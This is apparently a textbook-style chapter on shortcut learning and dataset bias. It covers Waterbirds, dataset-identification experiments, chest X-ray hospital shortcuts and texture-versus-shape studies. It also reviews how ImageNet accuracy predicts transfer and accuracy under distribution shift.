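High worst-group accuracy with a new head shows that the core feature is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the encoder's features can recover it on data like the balanced set. A low score is harder to interpret. The information may be absent, or it may need a non-linear head or more labelled examples. The score also depends on the fitting method. The L1 penalty improved it on Waterbirds, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may not find the best linear head. The L1 penalty also makes the result depend on how the features are rotated, because the penalty is larger when the same information is spread over more features.

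A feature can be decodable even when the original network doesn't use it enough to classify reliably. Izmailov and colleagues warn engineers against treating spurious correlations as harmless just because ERM learns good features. The encoder also keeps the spurious feature. When they fitted a head to predict the background from a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the head reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy. Fitting a new head to the same encoder with unbalanced data could therefore bring the shortcut back.

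A balanced set also breaks only the correlations that someone chose to balance, so a model that does well on it may still fail under another shift. Even for a known cue, retraining the head may not be enough. On images where shape and texture conflicted, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the head on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

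## Dataset bias in natural images, text and medical scans

Researchers planted most of the cues in the experiments so far, or at least named and labelled them. Ordinary datasets also contain unintended cues from photographers' habits, hospital equipment or the way annotators write.

### Telling datasets apart

If large photograph collections were all fair samples of the visual world, no classifier could tell which collection a picture came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this by training a linear classifier on hand-designed features of 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets. The classifier identified the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance. When they used only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. One dataset mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet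 had many racing cars.

They also trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. Average precision, which is high when images with cars rank above images without them, was 53.4% on the dataset a classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the others. But a classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on the other datasets, two of which were much easier. A change in score between datasets therefore reflects their difficulty as well as their biases.

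Later collections are far larger and draw on more of the internet. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and with CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from the wider web. They trained a modern convolutional network on a million images from each. It identified the source of 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Accuracy was at least 62.8% for every combination of three datasets they tested from a pool of six.

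The network might have been detecting differences in file compression, so Liu and He degraded both the training and test images. Accuracy was still 78.1% with heavy blurring and 68.4% with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They also checked for memorisation by dividing YFCC at random into three "pseudo-datasets". A network could memorise which image belonged to which set if there were few enough images, but it classified only a third of new images correctly.

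Liu and He also tested whether features learned by naming datasets help with naming objects. They froze encoders trained to name datasets and fitted linear probes for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An encoder trained on three datasets reached 27.7% accuracy and one trained on five reached 34.2%, compared with 6.7% for an encoder with random weights. Neither trained encoder had seen an ImageNet image or an object label, so learning to name datasets had taught them something about objects. But although they were good at naming datasets, their features were much less useful for naming objects than those from MoCo v3, a method that trains an encoder without labels and reached 76.7% with the same architecture.

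An encoder can also capture information about an image's origin without being trained to detect it. Liu and He fitted a linear probe to an encoder trained on ImageNet without labels, to tell whether images came from YFCC, CC or DataComp. The probe was 76.2% accurate, compared with 82.9% when they trained the whole network for the task. A new head fitted to data from several sources could therefore learn to use the source as a shortcut, as with the frozen audio encoders in SpurAudio.

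### What gives a dataset away

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) examines how the three collections differ by reducing each image to one kind of information and training a new classifier on the result.

| Information kept | Accuracy at naming the dataset |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
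| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The captions, which contain no pixels, show that the collections differ in subject matter as well as in processing. YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has more digital graphics. YFCC's images are also darker, which helps explain why average colour alone identifies an image's collection better than guessing.

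The figures overlap, so their sum does not explain the original 82.0%. They also describe the datasets more than any one network, because a new classifier can succeed with outlines alone even if the original classifier did not use them.

### Camera traps and sentence pairs

A wildlife camera stays in one place and photographs the same background thousands of times. Each location also has its own mix of species, so the background can help predict the animal. Beery and colleagues, who also reported the cow by the sea, used such images for a systematic study. They trained classifiers on images from ten locations, then tested them on images from the same cameras on other days and from new locations.

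The error rate was about 19% at the familiar locations and about 41% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal, which removed most of the background, lowered the rates to about 8% and 20%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Backgrounds can't be the whole explanation, since new locations also differ in lighting, camera angle and the animals that pass by.

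Text datasets also contain cues like the backgrounds in images. In MultiNLI, a language inference dataset, negation words are one cue and word overlap is another. When the first sentence of a training example contains every word of the second, the second usually follows from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 2019 they built a test set, HANS, in which the rule and its variants fail half the time. For example, "the nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "the pilot thanked the nurse", although the words are the same.

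BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's test data. On the HANS pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, it usually scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. McCoy, Min and Linzen then trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random choices in training. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on pairs like the nurse and the pilot ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The researchers could not have predicted these differences from the MultiNLI scores. The experiment also holds the training data fixed, which a comparison of two datasets does not.

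### Chest X-rays and hospitals

In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from these two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

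The two training sources differed greatly in how common pneumonia was. It appeared in 34.2% of 42,396 Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of 112,120 NIH images, so about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and breaks ties at random, therefore has an AUC of about

0.91 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) = 0.86.

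The first term covers pairs where the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, and the second covers pairs from the same source. This rule uses no information about the lungs, but it would achieve most of the network's internal score. It would also be easy for a network to learn, since Zech and colleagues trained another network that identified the source of more than 99.9% of images.

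To test this explanation, they selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources. The network now performed about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, because the hospitals and equipment stayed the same and only the association between source and pneumonia changed.

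The data used to build COVID-19 detectors early in the pandemic often contained an even stronger association. As Müller and Berens (2026) describe in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined a widely used dataset in which nearly all the positive images came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals and earlier dates. Networks trained on such data had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources and below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. They relied on clues such as written annotations, markers of the patient's left or right side, and patterns at the image border. A network could still use other clues after one was removed.

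### A 2026 benchmark of medical shortcuts

Müller and Berens compared methods for preventing such shortcuts. In their chest X-ray experiment, the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the spurious feature was the patient's sex. This cue was natural, but the researchers set its strength by selecting training images so that effusion and sex matched in 95% of cases.

Their encoder produced only four numbers, two for predicting effusion and two for predicting sex. They tested its effusion predictions on images where the two labels were unrelated, and on images where the training association was reversed. They also checked how well a simple classifier could recover each label from the two effusion numbers. The classifier gave each image the most common label among its 30 nearest neighbours.

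| Training method | AUC, unrelated | AUC, reversed | Effusion recovered | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.79 | 0.46 | 68% | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 76% | 67% |
| Rebalancing and independence penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 80% | 54% |

With ERM, the numbers meant for effusion predicted sex better than they predicted effusion. Rebalancing, which trains the network on extra copies of images with rare combinations, raised the AUC on the reversed test from 0.46 to 0.84. Adding a penalty on the statistical dependence between the two pairs of numbers barely changed the AUC, but it brought the accuracy of predicting sex from the effusion numbers close to the 50% expected from guessing. Measuring only the AUC, even on shifted data, would not have revealed this difference between the representations.

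The difference would matter to anyone who later fitted a new head to data in which sex and illness were again correlated. The encoder also had only four features, whereas an ordinary ResNet-18 has 512. A larger representation might hold both labels without losing information about effusion. Müller and Berens trained their ResNet-18 from scratch, so the results do not show how a large pretrained encoder would behave.

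### Texture or shape

The best-known claim about natural shortcuts is that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested it with cue-conflict images. They used a technique called style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 images from 16 categories and showed them to people and to convolutional networks. Their measure was

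shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

which leaves out answers that match neither cue.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers counted. A ResNet-50 chose the texture in 77.9%, and AlexNet in 57.1%. The ResNet-50 architecture can also learn to prefer shape. When the researchers replaced ImageNet's textures with the styles of random paintings and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

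The researchers suspected that ImageNet doesn't require a network to recognise whole shapes. A network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 10.0% of the images with painted textures. A network can therefore achieve much of its ImageNet accuracy from small details.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the texture in a cue-conflict image also contains colour and pieces of contour, and covers the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture category. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

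They removed one cue at a time instead of setting two cues against each other. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They suppressed texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping strong edges. The last three columns of the table show how much of the original accuracy remained.

| Observer | Accuracy on original images | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
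|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from disrupted local shape than from smoothed texture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50s also show the limits of ordinary accuracy, because the one that scored higher on the original images kept less than half as much of its accuracy as the other when the pieces were shuffled. However, the difference in their original scores means little, because the researchers had mostly selected images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

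The conflict test and the removal test can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Suppose a classifier's score is 3 × texture + 2 × shape, where each cue is +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant, and a positive score means "cat". A cat with an elephant's skin scores −3 + 2 = −1, so the classifier labels it "elephant". Texture outweighs shape in every such conflict, which gives a shape bias of 0%. But an ordinary cat still scores 2 with its texture removed and 3 with its shape removed, so the classifier can recognize it without texture.

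The result of a removal test depends on how much of each cue it removes. Burgert and colleagues measured that shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left 18% of an image's shape score, while a typical setting of the smoothing filter left 52% of its texture score. The comparison may therefore have made shape look more important. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) matched the two kinds of damage by how distinguishable the categories remained, and found stronger reliance on texture than on shape. They used blurring to suppress texture and grid distortion to suppress shape, and their conclusion is limited to those operations. Blurring also removes some contours, so matching the overall damage does not fully isolate texture.

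*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) questions whether cue-conflict images show either cue clearly. When convolutional networks could choose from their full set of labels, they identified the shape correctly in only 4% of these images and the texture in 21%. Shape bias also does not measure how often a network recognises either cue, because it is a ratio of correct answers. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

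The researchers built a new test that shows recognisable shapes and textures separately and scores how highly a network ranks the correct label. A ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But they had chosen ten categories that are easy to identify by shape and ten that are easy to identify by texture, so a different selection could change the measured preference. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to recognise both cues better, but accuracy was not a useful guide to which cue a network would follow when the two conflicted.

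The cue-conflict result remains good evidence that many ImageNet networks follow texture on cue-conflict images. It does not show that they cannot use shape, or that texture dominates on ordinary photographs. Texture is also not always a spurious feature. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, which makes sense when the classes include fields and residential areas.

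### Diagnosing a natural shortcut

Poor results on an external test set, such as X-rays from another hospital, are often the first sign of trouble, because researchers can run the test without guessing which cue the network uses. But a lower score may also come from sicker patients, different equipment or doctors who label images differently. A good score doesn't rule out bias either, since a network that detected chest drains instead of collapsed lungs could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

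Removing or changing a suspected cue gives more specific evidence, especially if the rest of the image stays the same. But someone has to suspect the right cue, and the network may use several cues that can replace one another. The alteration itself can also cause errors. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling pieces of an image creates artificial block edges and that smoothing leaves some texture behind. The Waterbirds network trained on grey backgrounds also does worse on other backgrounds simply because they are unfamiliar.

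Researchers can also train a classifier on the suspected cue alone. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained one on only the second sentence of each pair in language-inference data. It was right about 67% of the time on one dataset with three possible answers. The second sentences therefore contain clues to the label but, as with the captions in the dataset game, this does not prove that a model given both sentences uses them.

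Saliency maps try to show which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Grad-CAM, a common method, weights the last convolutional layer's activations by how strongly they affect the score for a class, then displays the result as a heat map. A heat map that highlights a hospital's marker is a useful warning that the network may be relying on it. However, a heat map that highlights the object does not prove that the network has learned the object's category. Zeng and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to their dataset classifier, which had never learned to name objects, and the maps highlighted elephants, tables and chairs.

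Saliency maps are also poorly suited to cues such as brightness or image sharpness, which have no single location. In a more basic check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found in 2018 that certain saliency methods still produced similar maps, which mostly reflected edges in the image.

Knowing which cue a network uses does not settle whether the cue is spurious. In Zech and colleagues' data, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, so if two X-rays looked equally suspicious, the one from Mount Sinai was more likely to show pneumonia. Using the hospital as a cue would improve predictions as long as the two groups of patients stayed the same. It would be a mistake at a third hospital, or in a system meant to report only what is visible in the lungs.

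Pooling images from different hospitals may not separate the cue from the disease. If every positive image comes from one hospital and every negative image from another, any difference between the hospitals predicts the label as well as the disease does. Separating the two effects requires sick and healthy patients from each hospital, or images of the same patients taken on both sets of equipment. Torralba and Efros noted a similar problem for photographs in general. Measuring a dataset's bias would require comparing it with the real visual world, and the comparison sample would itself be a dataset.

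## Comparing trained models on new tasks and shifted data

An engineer who needs an encoder can usually download dozens of trained networks, and often picks the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy. Several large comparisons have found that networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to do better on new tasks or new data, which supports this choice even though all of the networks may rely on shortcuts to some degree.

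### ImageNet accuracy and transfer

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet with the same settings, reaching accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%. They then tested each network on 12 other datasets, including images of food, flowers, aircraft, textures and scenes.

One percentage point means more at 95% accuracy than at 50%, so they converted each accuracy p into log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 68% counts about as much as a rise from 90% to 95%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer. They averaged the log odds over the 12 datasets and correlated this average with the log odds on ImageNet.

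| How the network was used | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, new head | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned on the new dataset | 0.96 |
| Same architecture, trained from scratch on the new dataset | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder from a public checkpoint, new head | 0.37 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence that accuracy is a good guide to feature quality. The third row suggests that some of the relationship comes from the architecture. On the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, the correlation for networks trained from scratch was 0.86, even though these networks were never trained on ImageNet.

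The last row shows how much the result depends on a common training recipe. Public checkpoints are trained networks that other teams have released, and for these the correlation was not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced the problem to four training choices:

- label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident;
- dropout, which randomly switches off features during training;
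- an extra classifier attached to a middle layer;
- the omission of a learned scale factor from batch normalisation, a step that standardises activations.

Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. With frozen encoders, they changed transfer accuracy about as much as switching from the worst architecture to the best, but they mattered much less after fine-tuning.

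Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy only slightly on some tasks that need finer distinctions than ImageNet's labels, even when the networks were fine-tuned. Stanford Cars has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. Inception v4, one of the best networks in the study, scored 93.3% on it when fine-tuned from ImageNet and 92.7% when trained from scratch. ImageNet contains more photographs of cars than Stanford Cars does, but has only ten classes for them.

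Fine-tuning still beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset. However, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* that, for a simple network, weights inherited from one task can lower accuracy on another when the two tasks have too little in common.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Results are similar when the data change but the classes stay the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every network did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

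They plotted one point per network, with its original accuracy on one axis and its new accuracy on the other, and fitted a straight line to each plot:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%
ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

For example, ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet images. The line predicts 66.7% on the new images, and the model scored 67.0%. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the lines to 100,000 random resamples. The 95% interval for the slope was 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet.

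Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. This is good evidence that the gains did not come merely from a decade of tuning on the same test images, since such gains should shrink on new images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

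### Accuracy on the line

A straight line cannot describe the whole range of accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the fitted line predicts 0% for a network with an original accuracy of 43%, although guessing would give 10%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, solve this by applying the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies before fitting the line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b.

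Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the transform turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data and shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
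| CIFAR-10, same classes drawn from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on ImageNet did the same on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. On the wildlife images, pretrained models followed a different line from those trained from scratch, perhaps because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than the wildlife images do.

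Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1, and an input is y times a fixed vector μ, plus normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weights θ is then correct with probability Φ(m), where

m = μ·θ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now suppose the shift multiplies μ by α, adds β times a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ. Substituting these changes gives

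Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × m + β(Δ·θ) / (γσ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen independently of it, so the last term is small, of order 1/√d. Dropping it leaves a line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops to 91.9% and one with 84.1% drops to 75.8%.

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the classifier's weights and the noise has the same shape before and after the shift. The researchers tested the second condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when they added equal, independent noise to every pixel, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

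### Nine losses with similar accuracy

Because training choices had spoiled the correlation for public checkpoints, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled comparison in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with nine different losses or penalties, eight times each. One of these, plain softmax, is ordinary cross-entropy. Another, cosine softmax, replaces each class score with the cosine of the angle between φ(x) and the class's row of W, divided by a constant called the temperature.

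| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen encoder | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid (one yes-or-no output per class) | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Dropout before the head | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Scores rescaled to a fixed length | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 91.2% |
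| Extra penalty on the head's weights | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Cosine softmax was 0.9 points better than plain softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points worse on Cars with the encoder frozen. Ranking the encoders by ImageNet accuracy would have put plain softmax last, even though its frozen features were the best for Cars and for most of the other seven transfer datasets. The researchers found the same pattern with a different architecture, Inception v3.

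On Cars, fine-tuning removed the gap between encoders trained with the two losses. The encoders differed mostly in the last third of the network, which fine-tuning changes substantially. After fine-tuning, the averages over all eight datasets were also close, at 86.2% for plain softmax and 85.1% for cosine softmax. Much of the remaining difference came from SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where the gap was 7.0 points with frozen encoders and 6.5 points after fine-tuning.

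### Class separation

Kornblith and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to how tightly the encoder packs each class. They measure the distance between two feature vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and define class separation as

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall).

This R² measures class separation, not the fit of a line. Suppose an encoder places a spaniel at 0 degrees, a setter at 60, and two breeds of cat at 180 and 240. The average cosine distance within classes, counting each animal's zero distance to itself, is 0.25. The average over all pairs is 1, so class separation is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75. If the encoder moved both dogs to one point and both cats to another, class separation would be 1. The encoder would then be ideal for telling dogs from cats, but no head could tell the breeds apart within either class.

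Across the losses, class separation had a rank correlation of −0.93 with average transfer accuracy. The researchers also varied class separation within a single loss, cosine softmax, by changing its temperature.

| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

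A rough calculation shows why temperature has this effect. For the correct class to have a probability of 99%, with the other 999 classes sharing the rest equally, its score must exceed each of theirs by log(99 × 999), or about 11.5. At a temperature of 0.01, its cosine must be 0.115 higher than theirs. At 0.08 it must be 0.92 higher, so the features must point almost exactly along the row for the correct class. This forces images of the same class to have similar features, even when the differences between them would be useful for another task.

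The last two rows of the table have the same ImageNet accuracy, so the extra separation did not help on the original task, and it lowered the score on Cars by 19.4 points. Accuracy can also improve with almost no change in separation, as it did when the researchers trained on altered copies of the images.

High separation helps when the classes stay the same. When the researchers replaced the ImageNet heads with new ones fitted on 40,000 images, the plain softmax encoder did worst. They describe the separated encoders as overfitted to the original classes rather than to the original images. Oxford-IIIT Pets, the only transfer dataset where slightly higher separation consistently helped, fits this explanation because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Meng and colleagues' theory implies the same, because an encoder that maps different inputs to the same representation is useful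 only for tasks where those inputs have the same answer.

### Neural collapse

The extreme case of class separation is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. They kept training classifiers after the training error had reached zero. The features of each class shrank towards the class average, the averages spread out until they were equally far apart, and the rows of the head lined up with these averages. The network then in effect assigned each input to the class with the nearest average.

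Their measure of the variability left within classes is

NC1 = (1/K) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. With a single feature and two equally common classes, the matrices are just numbers. If the class averages are −5 and +5 and the variance within each class is 4, NC1 is (4/25)/2 = 0.08. Complete collapse gives 0.

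Galanti, György and Hutter argued in 2021 that collapse can help transfer. They showed that if an encoder learns tight clusters for many classes, with enough examples of each, new classes drawn from the same population will also tend to form tight clusters. A few labelled examples are then enough to locate each cluster.

In 2022, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran disputed the wider significance of collapse. They found that it happened much less on test images than on training images, and that encoders with more collapse on their training data transferred worse.

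The two findings are compatible if the new tasks differ. A new class that resembles the old ones, such as another kind of animal, may well get its own cluster. But dividing an old class into finer types requires the within-class variation that collapse removes. Ordinary ImageNet training also stays well short of collapse. Kornblith and colleagues found that class separation under plain softmax peaked early in training and then fell, which may partly explain why its features transfer so well.

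### Networks that differ only by chance

Networks can differ even when the loss and the rest of the training recipe are the same. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The same training procedure can produce many different networks that do equally well on the held-out test, and which one an engineer gets depends on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test set and more than 2 points on pixelated versions of the photographs. They found similar differences among networks that detect eye disease when they tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The differences were far larger among the 100 copies of BERT in McCoy and colleagues' experiment.

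Miller and colleagues found an extreme case in models trained to detect tumours in images of breast tissue. The shifted test used images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with about 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. This comparison also included different architectures, but the variation remained after averaging each over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced it. The researchers suggest that images from the same slide may be so alike that the test set is effectively smaller than its number of images.

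Those experiments score the encoder and head together. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared encoders by fitting new heads for classes the networks had never seen. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates and weight decay. Some of these networks had nearly identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 but very different accuracy on CIFAR-100's classes.

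They also examined 20 architectures for which PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy, but for some architectures the older set transferred better. A measure of the features' effective dimension predicted transfer better than ImageNet accuracy did.

Language models with the same pretraining loss can also perform differently on later tasks. In 2022, Hong Liu and colleagues trained models to the same loss on simplified text datasets and found that larger models did better, as did models that continued training after the loss had stopped falling.

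### The range of accuracies and the use of the encoder

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 16 networks in the first comparison spanned 9.2 points of ImageNet accuracy, while the nine losses spanned only 0.9. A narrow range weakens any correlation because it reduces the variation that the fitted line explains without reducing the scatter around the line. If the first comparison had a tenth of its range and the same scatter, a correlation of 0.99 would fall to about 0.57.

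But a narrow range alone would not produce a gap of 23.6 points on Cars. The loss function affects frozen features in a way that does not show up in ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to prefer a modern ResNet to AlexNet, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two ResNet-50s that score 77% and 78% after different training.

Whether the engineer will freeze the encoder also matters. If the new dataset has enough labels, fine-tuning can correct the last layers, where the losses harm the representations most.

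But fine-tuning can reduce accuracy when the data later shift. Kumar and colleagues compared it on ten datasets with fitting a new head to a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate in distribution and about 7 points less accurate out of distribution. They attribute the lower accuracy out of distribution to the new head's random initial weights. While the head is still inaccurate, training changes the features of inputs like those in the training set, so they no longer match the features of other inputs. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning was more accurate than either method alone, both in and out of distribution.

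### When the line reverses

The kind of shift matters most. The Gaussian argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to the classifier's weights, but a change in a spurious correlation affects the features a network learned to use during training.

In this example, a core feature and a spurious feature each equal the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise with variance 1. A classifier adds the two features with different weights. The table shows its accuracy when the spurious feature's mean for each label stays the same, halves, becomes zero or changes sign.

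| Spurious weight relative to core weight | In distribution | Link halved | Link absent | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 86.2% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

If the link between the spurious feature and the label is only half as strong, some reliance on that feature still helps. If the link disappears or reverses, the classifier with the highest in-distribution accuracy does worst. A network that detects the core feature with less noise does better in every column. Accuracy on shifted data can therefore rise with in-distribution accuracy when networks differ mainly in how well they detect core features, and fall when they differ mainly in how much they rely on a spurious feature.

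Wrong training labels can also reverse the relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with coloured digits in which colour was less strongly linked to the label at test time than in training. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the shifted test when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

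The same reversal occurred on satellite images, but not when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the image, much as the earlier two-feature model used private features to memorise exceptions. In the paper's theoretical account, those details cause errors after the data shifts.

### Whether the benchmarks test spurious correlations

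If spurious correlations are common, it is puzzling that published comparisons so rarely show accuracy on shifted data falling as accuracy on the original data rises. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, also does surprisingly well in these comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets that each combine several sources, such as photographs and drawings. With careful tuning, ordinary training matched or beat the methods designed for shifted data.

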